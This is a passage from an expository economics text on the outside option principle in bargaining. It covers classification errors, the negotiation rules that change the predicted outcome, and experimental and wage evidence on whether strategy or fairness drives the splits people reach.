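This doesn't mean a weaker state should welcome a dangerous crisis. In the table, the risk of accidental war never raises its share above 50, and arming only wins back some of what the risk took away. But the risk can help a state that is weak because it is impatient. If its discount rate is 9% and the stronger state's is 1%, it gets only 10 when there is no risk of accident. A 5% yearly risk raises this to 20, even if a war would leave it with nothing and the stronger state with 40, because the stronger state can no longer wait with almost no loss. With the arms, the weaker state gets 27.5.

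These figures assume that both sides care only about average outcomes. Muthoo points out that the more risk-averse side gets a smaller share of what remains after the breakdown payoffs, because it is more eager to end the risk of breakdown. A state that fears for its survival may well be the more risk-averse side.

The risk also has to be one that a deal would remove. If a faulty warning system could start a war whether or not the states had settled, settling would make neither state safer, so the danger would give neither a reason to concede. Arming may make an accident more likely, in which case it changes λ as well as the payoffs.

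The argument also doesn't apply unchanged to a government that deliberately makes the crisis more dangerous, because that is a choice and the other side can ask whether the government would go through with it. In a model by Rasmusen, tougher bargaining makes breakdown more likely. The side with the larger share loses more from a breakdown and so has less reason to be tough, which pushes the parties towards an even split.

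### Common misclassifications

The most common mistake is to put an outside option in the disagreement point, which overstates the share of whoever has the better alternative. Wickelgren finds this mistake in a leading textbook on law and economics. In the textbook's example, Adam values his car at $3,000, Blair values it at $4,000, and a third person bids $3,200. The textbook suggests a price of $3,600, halfway between $3,200 and $4,000. But Blair would have paid $3,500 without the bid, which is already more than $3,200, so the bid should not change the price. Wickelgren admits making the same mistake in an earlier article about a government that could break a contract.

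In marriage, this mistake makes equality look harder to achieve than it is. Treating what each spouse would get from divorce as the disagreement point implies that the couple can share equally only if divorce would leave them equally well off. But if divorce is an outside option, they can share equally as long as neither would get more than half the gains of the marriage by leaving.

The opposite mistake is to treat income during delay as an outside option, which understates a party's claim. Suppose an inventor's product would earn 400 in total by itself and 1,000 with someone else's improvement. If the product is already on sale, she keeps earning while they negotiate, and her share is 700. Treating the 400 as an outside option would lead to a prediction of only 500.

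If she has not launched the product yet, she has to subtract the cost of doing so. In one of Wickelgren's examples, the launch would cost 100 and the product would then earn 500. After launching she could bargain for 750, which leaves 650 after the cost. That is more than the 500 she would get without launching, so the other inventor has to offer her 650 to make the launch unnecessary. An inside option that a party has not yet paid for works like an outside option.

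A small risk of breakdown is also easy to misjudge, because its effect depends on how large it is compared with the other reasons to settle. In an example from Muthoo, Aruna and Mohan are haggling over her house, and each day there is a tiny chance that the housing market will pick up. They would then trade with other people, and she would gain £3,000 and he would gain £7,000. If this risk is their main reason to settle, the price is £58,000 instead of £60,000, however tiny the chance. If they are also impatient, a tiny chance hardly changes the price. Leaving out Mohan's £7,000 would wrongly put the price above £60,000, at £61,500.

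Finally, a yearly income has to be converted to a total before it can be compared with the total value of the pie. At a discount rate of 5%, a worker who receives 20 a year during the talks has an inside option worth 400, so she has no reason to settle if the whole pie is worth 100.

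## Checking whether the rules of the negotiation support the principle

Even when an outside option is classified correctly, its effect depends on the rules of the negotiation. The calculations so far assumed that a party could leave only after refusing an offer, and that its outside option had a fixed value known to both sides. Many real negotiations work differently. With a pie of 100 and a discount factor of 0.9, a worker who could earn 30 elsewhere gets 47.4 under the standard rules, but under other rules she might get 30, 62 or 90.

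### Who can leave, and when

Under the standard rules, the firm always has a last chance to keep a worker who wants to leave. Binmore and colleagues think this describes traditional face-to-face bargaining. They contrast it with Avner Shaked's 1987 model, in which a party can leave after the other side refuses its offer. Shaked had in mind markets where traders make binding deals quickly by telephone. A trader can name a final price and hang up if the answer is no.

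Suppose only the worker can leave, and only when the firm has just refused her offer. The firm gets nothing if she leaves, so if it believes her offer is final, it will accept almost anything, and on her turn she can demand the whole 100. With a discount factor of 0.9, that is worth 90 to her a round earlier, so a firm that proposes first has to offer her 90. Whether the firm should believe her depends on her outside option. Cunyat gives the general solution, which for the same discount factor works out as follows.

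| Worker's outside option | What she gets if the firm proposes first |
|---|---|
| Below 42.6 | 47.4, as if she had no option |
| From 42.6 to 81 | Anything from the option divided by 0.9 up to 90 |
| Above 81 | 90 |

An outside option of 30 still has no effect. When the firm refuses her offer, she can leave for 30 or wait a round for 47.4, which is worth 42.6 now, so she waits. With an option of 85 she would certainly leave, because waiting a round would get her at most 90, which is worth 81 now.

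With an option of 60, her pay depends on what the two sides expect. If the firm expects her to stay after a refusal, she gets 66.7. If it expects her to leave, she can get 90. Either expectation can be self-fulfilling. Suppose she makes a final offer, the firm refuses, and she stays after all. The firm decides that she was bluffing and offers her 66.7 in the next round. That is worth 60 now, so she gains nothing by staying instead of leaving as she had threatened. As rounds become very short, the range of what she can get widens, with the deal-me-out figure of 60 at the bottom and 100 at the top.

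*Opting out* (2004) describes an experiment comparing "bazaars", in which only the responder can leave, with "high-tech markets", in which the proposer can leave too. Once the analysis allows for the many participants who disliked unequal splits, the results fit the prediction that first proposers do better in high-tech markets.

The range is wider still if both sides can leave after any refusal. Ponsatí and Sákovics (1998), in *Rubinstein bargaining with two-sided outside options*, showed that a continuum of outcomes is then possible, some with long delays, even if both sides get nothing by leaving. Suppose the firm makes an offer and threatens to walk out if the worker refuses. If it stayed, the worker would make the next offer and could make the same threat, which might leave the firm with no more than its outside option. The firm would then lose nothing by walking out now, so its threat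 is credible. The worker's threat is credible for the same reason when she makes an offer.

By the formula in Cunyat's survey, if the firm has no alternative and proposes first, a worker with nothing elsewhere can end up with any share from 0 to 90. With an option of 30 she gets between 30 and 90, and with an option of 60 between 60 and 90. So even a small option raises her minimum share, which it would not do under the standard rules. But split-the-difference doesn't replace deal-me-out here, because the theory doesn't determine where in the range her share will fall.

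*On the role of outside options in wage renegotiation* reaches a similar result when only the worker can leave. In its model, a worker with a better outside offer reopens talks with her employer and can quit after any refusal, whoever made the proposal. If both are patient enough, her wage can be anything from the value of the outside offer to everything the two can produce together. She may also actually quit, which never happens under the standard rules when a deal is worthwhile.

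Economists have not settled how much weight to give the standard rules. In 1988, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten used a different bargaining model and reached what Binmore and colleagues call "strikingly different conclusions" about outside options. The two models are not strictly comparable, but Binmore and colleagues found the difference worrying and called for more research.

The main practical question is whether the other side can improve its offer after hearing that a party is about to leave. An employer can usually do this when an employee says she is quitting, so the standard rules are a reasonable approximation. They are less accurate when a seller has two bidders on the telephone and will sign with one of them within minutes.

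### When one side makes every offer

Some parties never get to propose terms. A large employer may offer a standard contract and ignore requests to change it, so an applicant can only accept, wait or go elsewhere.

Suppose the firm makes every offer and the worker has an outside option of 30. Let w be the most she can get in any equilibrium. If she refuses an offer, she can take 30 now or wait for at most w, which is worth 0.9w to her now. The firm never has to offer more than the larger of these. If w were above 30, w could be no more than 0.9w, which is impossible. So she gets at most 30, and because she can always take the outside option, she gets exactly 30. If she had no outside option, she would get nothing, however patient she was.

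Deal-me-out still gives the right answer here, with a baseline share of zero, so every outside option binds. If she made all the offers instead, she would get 100, less whatever she needed to give the firm to match its outside option, and her own outside option would be irrelevant.

Binmore and colleagues leave these models out of their survey because the models give all the bargaining power to the side that makes the offers, which is not what people usually mean by bargaining. But for a party facing take-it-or-leave-it offers, gaining the right to make counter-offers may be worth more than finding a better alternative. The worker with 30 elsewhere would get 47.4 if she and the firm took turns making offers, but only 45 if the firm still made all the offers and she raised her outside option to 45.

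### When the alternative is another negotiation

An alternative is harder to value if it is only a chance to bargain with someone else. In Abreu and Manea's model, a seller who doesn't reach a deal with one buyer can bargain with another. Suppose the good is worth 10 to the first buyer, 7 to the second and nothing to the seller. In each round the seller chooses a buyer, and a coin toss decides whether the seller or that buyer proposes a price. If the other refuses, the seller chooses again. All three are equally patient.

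When two buyers value the good at h and l, with h the larger, and the players are very patient, the outside option principle predicts a price of max(h/2, l). Here that is 7. If nobody's behaviour depends on earlier refusals, the seller almost always sells to the first buyer, but she approaches the second just often enough to make the first worry about losing the good. With a discount factor of 0.99, she approaches the second buyer with a probability of about 1 in 80 and can expect 6.93.

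If behaviour can depend on earlier refusals, any price from 5 to 10 is possible.

Prices below 7 arise when the seller too often returns to a buyer who has just refused. In one equilibrium with a discount factor of 0.99, she can expect only 6. She returns to the first buyer 99.5% of the time after he refuses, and to the second 95% of the time after he refuses, so she can't use one buyer to get a better price from the other. She can always expect at least 5, because she could get that much if the second buyer didn't exist.

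Prices above 7 depend on the seller's threat to waste time. Suppose that if the first buyer refuses her offer, she spends the next two rounds in fruitless talks with the second buyer before coming back, but if she refuses the first buyer's offer, they meet again in the next round. The first buyer then waits three rounds after its own refusal, while the seller waits only one after hers, so the buyer bargains as if it were three times as impatient as she is. It gets a quarter of the 10, and the price is 7.5. If the fruitless talks lasted eight rounds, the price would be 9.

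She is willing to go through with the delay because, if she returned early, everyone would start to expect the ordinary price of about 7. Even if the second buyer valued the good at only 1, one round of fruitless talks could raise the price from 5 to 6.7. The principle predicts that such a weak option would have no effect.

Some of the other equilibria involve long, costly delays, and in some the second buyer may get the good even though the first values it more.

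Abreu and Manea propose two restrictions that rule out these departures from the principle when players are very patient:

- *The odds of a sale to a buyer don't explode after talks with that buyer fail.* The odds of selling to that buyer rather than the other may rise, but by no more than some fixed factor. The factor can be 10 or 1,000, so this excludes only extreme loyalty. In the example with an expected price of 6, suppose the second buyer has just refused and the seller then tries the first. If the first also refuses, the odds of selling to the first rise about 3,700-fold. The jump grows without limit as the players become more patient.
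- *The seller never approaches a buyer hoping that the talks will fail.* Her prospects may improve after a refusal, but not by enough to make up for the lost round. This excludes the deliberate waste of time.

The first restriction stops the price from settling below max(h/2, l), and adding the second stops it from settling above. When the buyers' values are 10 and 7, both restrictions are necessary because the second alone still allows prices close to 10. If the second buyer's value is below 5, the second restriction is enough.

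Sometimes the seller can't choose whom she meets. Abreu and Manea also analyse random matching, in which chance picks one of the buyers in each round. She can no longer avoid the first buyer for a set number of rounds or keep returning to the same one, but a range of prices remains. They prove that with very patient players her expected price can't fall below h/4 + l/2, which is 6 in the example. They also construct an equilibrium in which she gets

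(4h + l − √(12h² − 12hl + l²))/4,

or about 6.7. The highest possible price is still 10. The table compares the two arrangements for very patient players when the first buyer values the good at 10.

| Second buyer's value | Principle predicts | Seller chooses whom to approach | Chance decides whom she meets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 5 to 10 | 5 |
| 7 | 7 | 5 to 10 | From about 6.7 or lower, but not below 6, up to 10 |
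| 10 | 10 | 5 to 10 | 10 |

A seller can end up worse off when one buyer values the good more. If both buyers valued it at 7 and the seller met one of them at random, the price would be 7. If one buyer instead valued it at 10, the price could drop to 6.7.

The order of offers also matters. In some models, a buyer who refuses an offer makes the next one, so the seller can't turn straight to the other buyer, and once she has approached the first buyer she can't get more than 5.

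Someone counting on a rival bidder can apply the two restrictions to their own case. Abreu and Manea's result supports the usual prediction if that person does not tend to go back to whoever has just turned them down, and if a refusal would be bad news for them.

### When the other side cannot check the option

A worker can claim to have a job offer worth 60 whether or not it exists. Van Damme and Lang (2024), in *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information*, study bargainers who know everything about each other except how well each would do without a deal. They show that when two people divide a sum of money under a procedure that always leads to agreement, their expected shares can't depend on these private payoffs. The theorem assumes that some deal would be better for both sides whatever their alternatives are.

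The argument is simple when the two sides' alternatives are unrelated. If workers who claimed a good alternative got more and the talks never failed, every worker would make the claim, since none would ever have to take the alternative. So workers can get more by claiming a good alternative only if the claim carries some risk that the talks will fail. Van Damme and Lang's main contribution is to prove that this result still holds when the alternatives are related, for example if a worker tends to have good offers when the firm has few applicants.

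The negotiation manual *Getting to Yes* advises people to improve their best alternative to a negotiated agreement, or BATNA: "The better your BATNA, the greater your power". Under the outside option principle, this advice applies only to options that bind. Even an option that would bind may get its holder no more than a bluffer would get if the other side can't check it.

Secrecy can help someone with a poor alternative. Suppose the firm knows only that the worker can get either 10 or 60 elsewhere. To be sure of an agreement, it must offer at least 60. If it offers 50 instead, it keeps 50 when her alternative is 10 and gets nothing when it is 60. Offering 60 is better for the firm on average if the chance that she has the good alternative is more than one in five. A worker with 10 then gets 60, although she would get only about 50 if the firm knew the truth. A worker with 60 benefits from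 showing the firm her written offer if it might otherwise offer only 50.

### Stubborn bargainers

A bargainer may also be unsure whether the other side is rational. Suppose a few people always demand 70 out of 100 and never accept less. If only those people demanded 70, anyone who heard the demand would know that holding out was useless and would settle for 30. Rational people would then start demanding 70 too. In equilibrium some of them do, and the two sides lose time while each waits for the other to give in.

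An outside option can stop this even if it is worth less than the baseline share. Compte and Jehiel (2002) show in *On the Role of Outside Options in Bargaining with Obstinate Parties* that if leaving is better than accepting the stubborn demand, then in the only equilibrium, rational bargainers reveal that they are not stubborn as soon as possible. Suppose each side has an outside option of 33. A rational person who hears a demand for 70 will leave rather than take 30, so pretending to be stubborn no longer helps. Two rational people settle at once on 52.6 and 47.4, the same split as if neither had an outside option.

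An outside option protects someone only if it is worth more than what a stubborn person would leave them. If some people insist on 60 out of 100 instead of 70, an option worth 33 gives no protection because accepting the remaining 40 is better, and rational people will imitate the demand for 60.

Heggedal, Helland and Knutsen (2022), in *The Power of Outside Options in the Presence of Obstinate Types*, tested this with a pie that shrank by a tenth each round. In some games they added robot players that always demanded 70% and told the participants how common the robots were. An outside option worth a third of the pie sharply reduced imitation of the robots and delay. In games without robots, it reduced delay but not imitation, apparently because people had no shared idea of what a stubborn opponent would demand. Participants also left more often than the theory predicts, and some gave up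 money to avoid an unequal deal. As a result, outside options did not make the bargaining more efficient overall.

*Outside options, reputations, and the partial success of the Coase conjecture* (Fanning, 2022) combines possible stubbornness with a buyer who privately knows their value for the good and their outside option. If the chance of stubbornness is tiny and buyers are varied enough, the seller can in effect make one final offer. The price must be below the larger of the lowest outside option a buyer might have and half the lowest value a buyer might place on the good. If these amounts are 10 and 40, a seller who asks for just under 40 will lose a buyer who values the good at 80 but could get 45 elsewhere, although both would have gained from a sale at 30.

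### Options that hurt their holder

Under the standard rules, an outside option never makes its holder worse off. It can do so when the other side has private information.

In *The Perverse Effects of Outside Options on Strategic Delay in Bargaining*, Wickelgren considers a seller who doesn't know how much a buyer values the good. A buyer with a low value can reveal it by answering slowly, because delay hurts an eager buyer more. Eager buyers gain nothing by copying a long enough delay, so they accept the seller's first price at once. If the seller can break off the talks and sell on the open market, a buyer with a low value can't risk waiting as long, and a slow answer becomes weaker evidence of a low value. Some eager buyers then hold out too, and the seller ends up with less than if she had no other market.

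An outside option can also leave a buyer worse off. Suppose a seller sets every price and doesn't know whether the buyer values the good at 100 or 40, which are equally likely, and the buyer has no outside option. A buyer who values the good at 100 can wait, knowing that the seller will later want to sell to buyers who value it at 40. According to the Coase conjecture, a seller who can change prices quickly will end up charging close to 40 from the start.

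If every buyer also has an alternative worth 1, the seller will never need to charge less than 39. A buyer who values the good at 40 can then gain at most 1 by waiting, and would rather take the alternative now. If those buyers don't wait, the seller has no reason to cut the price later and can charge 99 throughout. A buyer who values the good at 100 then gets 1 instead of about 60. In *Outside Options and the Failure of the Coase Conjecture*, Board and Pycia (2014) prove that in a general version of this situation the seller always charges the monopoly price.

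Both cases depend on private information about how much the buyer wants the good, so a party whose circumstances are well known has less reason to worry about either case.

### Options that change over time

The calculations so far have usually assumed that delay reduces the value of the pie and of the outside option at the same rate. Cunyat notes that the principle fails if the pie itself decays. Suppose a farm and a worker are bargaining over a harvest worth 100 that loses a tenth of its remaining value each round, while the worker can take another job worth 30 at any time. Neither side otherwise minds waiting. After twelve rounds the harvest is worth 28.2, less than the other job, so she will leave. The game therefore has an end, and we can work backwards from it.

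In the round before that, the harvest is worth 31.4. It is the worker's turn to propose, and she can take all of it because the farm would get nothing by refusing. In each earlier round, the proposer keeps the value the harvest would lose if they waited another round. In the first round, therefore, the farm has to offer her 62.2. If the harvest decayed in smaller steps, her pay would approach 65, the split-the-difference prediction. The harvest is worth 70 more than her other job, and the two sides share that 70 equally because it is all that delay can destroy. Her other job now raises her pay by about 15, but it would have no effect if it lost value along with the harvest.

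The outside option may also rise and fall unpredictably. In *Dynamic Outside Options and Optimal Negotiation Strategies*, McClellan (2024) studies a stronger party, the principal, who can commit in advance to a plan for negotiating with an agent whose outside option keeps changing. When the agent is tempted to leave, the principal's best plan is to promise a gradually larger share and allow more time to explore the option. The principal does worse when the option is more valuable, but better when it is more volatile or tends to rise. This is probably because volatility or an upward trend makes the extra time worth more to the agent, so the principal can offer a smaller share with it. An employee whose prospects are uncertain but improving may therefore face a tougher employer. The result depends on the principal keeping to the plan, which players in alternating-offers bargaining cannot promise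 to do.

In *Randomly available outside options in bargaining*, Ponsati and Sákovics (2001) study parties who can't be sure of a chance to leave, because such chances arise at random after a refusal. Options of intermediate value again allow a continuum of outcomes, some with delay. If the options are very valuable, the parties may put off a deal to see whether a chance to leave arises.

An offer can change the other side's outside option. Cunyat describes a model in which each offer raises what the other side would get by leaving, as might happen if an arbitrator would later take past offers into account. The parties begin with offers that aren't serious, because a generous one would give the other side a reason to leave at once. If they lose little enough by leaving, they may skip the talks altogether.

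### A checklist

- **Can the other side improve its offer after hearing that a party is leaving?** If it can't, a binding option may earn its holder more than the option is worth.
- **Can both sides walk out after any refusal?** If so, work out a range of possible deals instead of a single figure.
- **Do both sides make offers?** A party that can only accept or refuse has a baseline share of zero.
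- **Is the alternative a firm offer?** If it is only a chance to bargain with someone else, ask whether the party would really turn to that person after a refusal.
- **Can the other side check what the option is worth?** A party with a strong option needs proof, while one with a weak option may do better if nobody can check.
- **Does the option keep its value while the pie shrinks?** If it does, split-the-difference is the better estimate.

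## Checking the prediction against experiments and wages

Experiments support the principle's main prediction fairly well. When two people are equally patient, an outside option worth less than half of what they are dividing usually has little effect on the deal. Experiments give less support to the reasoning behind the prediction, because people often ignore differences in patience, refuse offers they would gain from accepting, and make concessions in response to threats that should not be credible. Wages seem to respond very little to unemployment benefits, as the principle predicts if workers would not quit their jobs to become unemployed.

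### Tests in which people could leave

In the first laboratory test, *An Outside Option Experiment* (1989), Binmore, Shaked and Sutton compared the strategic prediction, deal-me-out, with the conventional one, split-the-difference. They concluded that deal-me-out "performs well in comparison with the conventional predictor".

That comparison shows only which of two formulas came closer. Heggedal and colleagues cite this experiment as one in which some people turned down an offer and then proposed a deal that would have given them less, which a player who cared only about money would never do.

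In *Reference points in sequential bargaining*, Brekke, Ciccone and colleagues repeated the test with more extreme options. Their participants took turns making offers over a shrinking pie. Only the person who had just received an offer could leave, in which case the other got nothing. Some participants got their outside options at random, and others earned them by competing at a task. In both cases, only binding options changed the split.

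People insisted on something like payment for their contributions, meaning the part of the pie that each person brought to the table and could not use anywhere else. They did not do the same for outside options they had worked for. In the standard theory, these contributions are irrelevant. Brekke and colleagues propose a model in which people feel a loss if they get a smaller share than they put in. Someone facing such an offer has an extra reason to refuse, because a counter-offer can remove the loss, so the proposer has to offer more.

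Suppose each unit of loss counts double and the discount factor is 0.9. By their formula, a first proposer who contributed 60 of the 100 gets 60.8, compared with 52.6 in the standard model. One who contributed everything gets 76.3. An outside option doesn't have this effect, even if people feel anything below it as a loss, because nobody gets less than their outside option in equilibrium.

The results only partly fit the model. Proposers who had earned a larger contribution than their opponent got a larger share, but responders who had done so did not. Randomly assigned contributions made no difference.

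In *Do people exploit their bargaining power?*, Binmore, Morgan and colleagues (1991) compared negotiations that break down by a player's choice with negotiations that break down by chance. In theory, a fallback worth less than its holder's baseline share helps the holder only when the breakdown happens by chance. Brekke and colleagues count the results as further support for the principle.

Deal-me-out also did well in a setting without binding contracts. Dufwenberg, Servátka and Vadovič (2016), in *Honesty and Informal Agreements*, give the example of a hospital that can pay for a doctor's training. The training makes the doctor more productive, but the doctor could then leave for another hospital, and the first hospital could refuse to raise the doctor's pay. They can only promise not to take advantage of each other. In the model, honest people keep such promises but find it unpleasant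 to resist the temptation to break them.

The experiment tested four models of what people would agree on. Two start from split-the-difference and two from deal-me-out. In one model of each pair, the cost of resisting temptation enters into what people divide equally, and in the other it only limits which deals they will accept. Deal-me-out with temptation as a limit clearly performed best. However, this model assumes that people share equally if that leaves both better off than having no agreement, and doesn't derive this from a theory of offers and threats. The experiment therefore supports the formula more than the strategic argument for it.

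Having a second possible partner may not help much. In *Using Experiments to Compare the Predictive Power of Models of Multilateral Negotiations*, Deck and Thomas (2016) let a buyer who wanted only one trade negotiate freely with two sellers, who were either identical or differed in how much value a trade with them would create. Either way, the buyer usually traded with a high-value seller on terms that Deck and Thomas could not distinguish from those reached with only one seller present.

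This result fits a model in which the buyer bargains with the sellers one at a time. If the sellers are identical, a buyer who gives up on the first can expect only another even split with the second, so threatening to switch gives the buyer no leverage. The result is harder to reconcile with the competitive outcome in Abreu and Manea's model, where a seller facing two identical buyers gets everything. People may need an actual offer from a rival before they can use that rival as leverage.

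### Where the theory predicts badly

A much broader experiment gave the theory less support. Kahn and Murnighan (1993), in *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options*, varied the discount factor, the chance of a breakdown, the second player's outside option, whether a player could opt out, and who went first. Each variable had two values, which gave 32 combinations and 16 different predictions.

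The data largely refuted those predictions, and the bargaining often wasted money. Players without an outside option demanded more than the theory predicted, and players with one seemed to expect this. But people did tend to get or demand more when the theory predicted a larger share. Anbarci and Feltovich (2017), in *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?*, estimated this response at 48% to 88% of the predicted size, depending on the measure.

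The prediction fits especially poorly when the players differ in patience. Zwick and Mak, in *Gaming with Fairness*, review a 1990 experiment by Weg and colleagues in which pairs divided 60 Israeli shekels that lost value at a different rate for each player. The theory predicted that the first proposer would get 91% when the discount factors were 0.9 for the first proposer and 0.5 for the other player, and 18% when they were reversed. On average, first proposers did better when they were the less patient player, and a simple model of equal payoffs fitted the data well.

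This matters for deal-me-out because the formula depends on a baseline split. In the earlier calculations, a worker nine times as impatient as the firm got only 10, so an option of 15 raised her pay. If people tend to share equally despite such differences, she may get closer to 50, and the option of 15 won't raise her pay.

Yet very unequal baselines sometimes appear. In another 1990 experiment, Rapoport and colleagues charged each player a fixed sum for every round of delay. When one player paid 0.1 shekels and the other 2.5, theory predicted that the low-cost player would get all or nearly all of the 30 shekels at stake, and low-cost players generally did once they had experience.

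Zwick and Mak think the difference comes from whether the weaker player can reduce the inequality by refusing offers. When the money shrinks by a percentage each round, repeated refusals push both payoffs towards zero, and so towards equality. When each round has a fixed cost, refusing only widens the gap.

Weg and Zwick (1994) tested this by adding an outside option worth nothing. Two people divided $20, and each round of delay cost one of them $2 and the other 10 cents. In some games a player could quit, leaving both with nothing except the costs they had already run up. A player who cared only about money would accept a small positive offer rather than quit, so the option should not have changed the outcome.

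It changed the outcome a great deal. The table shows how often the low-cost player got at least 80% of the money by the third time people played.

| Who made the first offer | Without the option to quit | With the option to quit |
|---|---|---|
| Low-cost player | 59% | 0% |
| High-cost player | 28% | 11% |

High-cost players quit in only 4 of 108 games, but the possibility was enough to make their opponents ask for less. A player who is offered $2 out of $20 gives up only $2 by quitting, while the other player loses $18. A low-cost player who thinks an insulted opponent might quit therefore has good reason to offer more.

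This is strong evidence against basing the credibility test on money alone. A threat that would be empty from a player who wants only money can be credible from one who also dislikes being treated badly.

### How far people use a better position

Many experiments vary the disagreement point instead of an outside option, because both people receive a payment if they fail to agree.

Anbarci and Feltovich ran an experiment of this kind. Their 176 participants at the University of Aberdeen bargained in pairs over £10. Beforehand, each spent five minutes turning strings of letters into numbers, earning 15 pence for every string completed. Each person's total was what they would receive if the talks failed. Some people had shorter strings and so usually earned more, although this wasn't in the instructions.

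Half of the participants played a demand game, in which each person named an amount without knowing the other's demand. If the two demands came to more than £10, both got only their earnings from the task. The other half had two minutes to exchange proposals freely. The £10 kept its full value until time ran out, so waiting could hurt people only if they failed to agree in time and were left with just their earnings from the task. Split-the-difference is therefore the right benchmark here, and Anbarci and Feltovich use it.

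They measured how much a person's share rises when their own no-deal payment increases by £1, and how much it falls when the other person's does. Split-the-difference predicts a change of 50 pence in each case, for a total response of 1. In about a quarter of the pairs, one person had earned more than £5 and would have lost money by accepting an equal split. The table gives the total response among pairs that reached agreement. The deal-me-out column assumes an even baseline split.

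| | Split-the-difference predicts | Deal-me-out would predict | Demand game | Free bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither person had more than £5 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.68 |
| One person had more than £5 | 1 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.87 |

When an equal split was acceptable to both, people responded too little, especially in the demand game, where an equal split is a safe guess for someone who can't hear the other's demand. When an equal split would have left one person worse off, the response was clearly too small only in the demand game. In free bargaining, the 95% confidence interval was 0.72 to 1.02, which is consistent with a full response.

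The weak response in the first row is better explained by people being drawn to an equal split than by deal-me-out, which the theory doesn't predict under these rules. Among pairs that agreed, 54% in the demand game and 42% in free bargaining divided the money equally when neither had more than £5. When one did, the figures fell to 5% and 8%.

Both formulas predict a total of 1 in the second row, so that row can't be used to distinguish them, but they differ in how the total is made up. For the person with more than £5, split-the-difference predicts a response of half to each person's payment, while deal-me-out predicts a full response to that person's own payment and none to the other's.

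People sometimes agree to an equal split even when one of them could get much more without a deal. Anbarci and Feltovich describe a 1982 experiment by Hoffman and Spitzer in which one person could get about 80% of the money or more without a deal, yet many pairs still divided it equally. The pairs bargained face to face and had to sign a form together, which probably made it harder for the favoured person to insist on more.

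### Is it strategy or fairness?

An equal split is weak evidence for deal-me-out, because self-interested bargainers and people who simply like equality will both choose 50–50 when the two sides are equally patient and neither outside option binds. The experiments that support the principle might therefore show mostly that people like to share equally.

Economists have argued about this since the 1980s. In the *ultimatum game*, one person proposes a division and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. A purely selfish responder would take any positive amount. Zwick and Mak recount that proposers offered far more than the minimum and that responders often rejected offers below half. Werner Güth and Reinhard Tietz concluded that concern for justice would "seriously destroy the prospects of exploiting strategic power".

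In 1991, Binmore and colleagues replied that people facing an unfamiliar game start with an equal split because it is an obvious compromise. As they come to understand the game, they move towards strategies that take better account of their position, and they often call the new outcome fair.

A later experiment by Binmore, Swierzbinski and Tomlinson (2007) supports this account. Participants first played against robots that steered them towards a particular kind of outcome, such as equal payoffs. When they then played each other, they began by doing what they had learned from the robots and gradually moved to one of the game's equilibria. But Weg and colleagues found no sign of learning in their experiment on patience.

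People may also choose an equal split because they can't work out who is in the stronger position. *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (2025) studies three people who divide a sum by majority vote, with unequal default payments if they never agree. When there is only one round, it is obvious that the person with the smallest default will accept the smallest share. With two rounds, the person with the larger default may accept less, because what each person will accept depends on who will propose next. The study links greater complexity to more equal outcomes.

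People seem to favor an exact 50–50 split for more than its lower inequality. In an experiment by Güth and colleagues (2001), proposers chose between keeping 85% and keeping a smaller share. They chose 85% much less often when the smaller share was exactly 50% than when it was 45% or 55%. If they had only wanted to reduce inequality, a five-point difference should hardly have mattered.

But people do dislike unequal treatment and will accept less to avoid it, as some did in the experiment by Heggedal and colleagues. Holding out for half can't explain why they left, since leaving got them only a third of the pie.

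Zwick and Chen (1999) had pairs divide HK$50 and varied what each refusal cost the two players. Weaker players were more willing to refuse a deal and ask for a more equal one when refusing cost them little and cost their opponent a lot. With experience, they refused in this way less often, while the stronger players' demands did not fall.

Fairness also matters when the stakes are high. In the British television show *Divided*, three strangers built up a jackpot by answering quiz questions and then had to agree on who got which of three unequal shares. The jackpots averaged £33,512. Van Dolder, van den Assem and colleagues (2015), in *Standing United or Falling Divided?*, found that contestants who had contributed more claimed more and took home more. All three got nothing if they failed to agree, so the show doesn't test outside options.

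Zwick and Mak suggest that people also care where an advantage comes from. They argue that bargainers accept that someone with a good outside option will get more, but resist an advantage that comes only from the rules, such as the right to make the only offer. Similarly, a basketball team may use its taller players but not a floor that slopes in its favour. If they are right, a worker who faces take-it-or-leave-it offers should do better than the theory's baseline of zero.

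An experiment can separate fairness from strategy only if the two would lead to different deals. The table compares four possible designs, all with a pie of 100.

| The weaker side has | People who want equality | Strategic theory | Split-the-difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outside option of 30, with equal patience | 50 | 50 | 65 |
| An outside option of 60, with equal patience | 60 | 60 | 80 |
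| An outside option of 30, with a much higher fixed cost of delay | 50 | About 30 | 65 |
| A payoff of 30 if chance ends the talks | 50 | Up to 65 | 65 |

The first two designs are good tests of split-the-difference but can't distinguish between the other explanations. Even people who want equality have to offer 60 to someone who could leave with 60, and that is also the most equal deal available. The successful tests with binding options therefore don't rule out fairness as an explanation.

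The third design separates them. Weg and Zwick's experiment comes close to it, although their outside option was worth nothing. In that experiment, players with high costs got more than strategic theory predicts once they could quit. The fourth design has to be compared with the first, as in the 1991 experiment on chosen and forced breakdown. A strategic bargainer has reason to behave differently in the two cases, while someone who looks only at the amounts does not.

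Deal-me-out is a reasonable guide when the two sides are in otherwise similar positions. It is less reliable when it predicts a very unequal deal, especially if the weaker side would lose little by ruining the deal for both.

### Unemployment and the wage bargain

Many labour market models put unemployment in the disagreement point, and the main question has been whether it belongs there. Robert Hall and Paul Milgrom argued in 2008 that the cost of delay matters more. Once a firm and a worker have found each other and both would gain from a deal, neither wants to go back to searching, so the credible threat for each is to refuse the current offer and keep bargaining.

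In the earlier example, raising benefits from 30 to 40 added 5 to a worker's pay if unemployment was the disagreement point, and nothing if she could become unemployed only by quitting. The effect is in between if she would become unemployed only through an accidental breakdown in bargaining. If impatience is four times as important as the risk of breakdown, the extra 10 counts for only a fifth of its value, and her pay rises by 1.

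The issue also affects how economists explain recessions. Being unemployed is worse when jobs are scarce. If that strongly reduced wages, firms would have a reason to keep hiring. If wages instead depend mainly on the cost of delay, they fall less and employment falls more. Talamàs lists Hall and Milgrom's paper among several on whether models can produce realistic swings in employment.

Changes in unemployment benefits directly test the prediction. Talamàs reports that Jäger, Schoefer, Young and Zweimüller found wages to be insensitive to sharp increases in benefits. This is strong evidence against putting benefits in the disagreement point, and it fits the view that workers can't credibly threaten to quit into unemployment.

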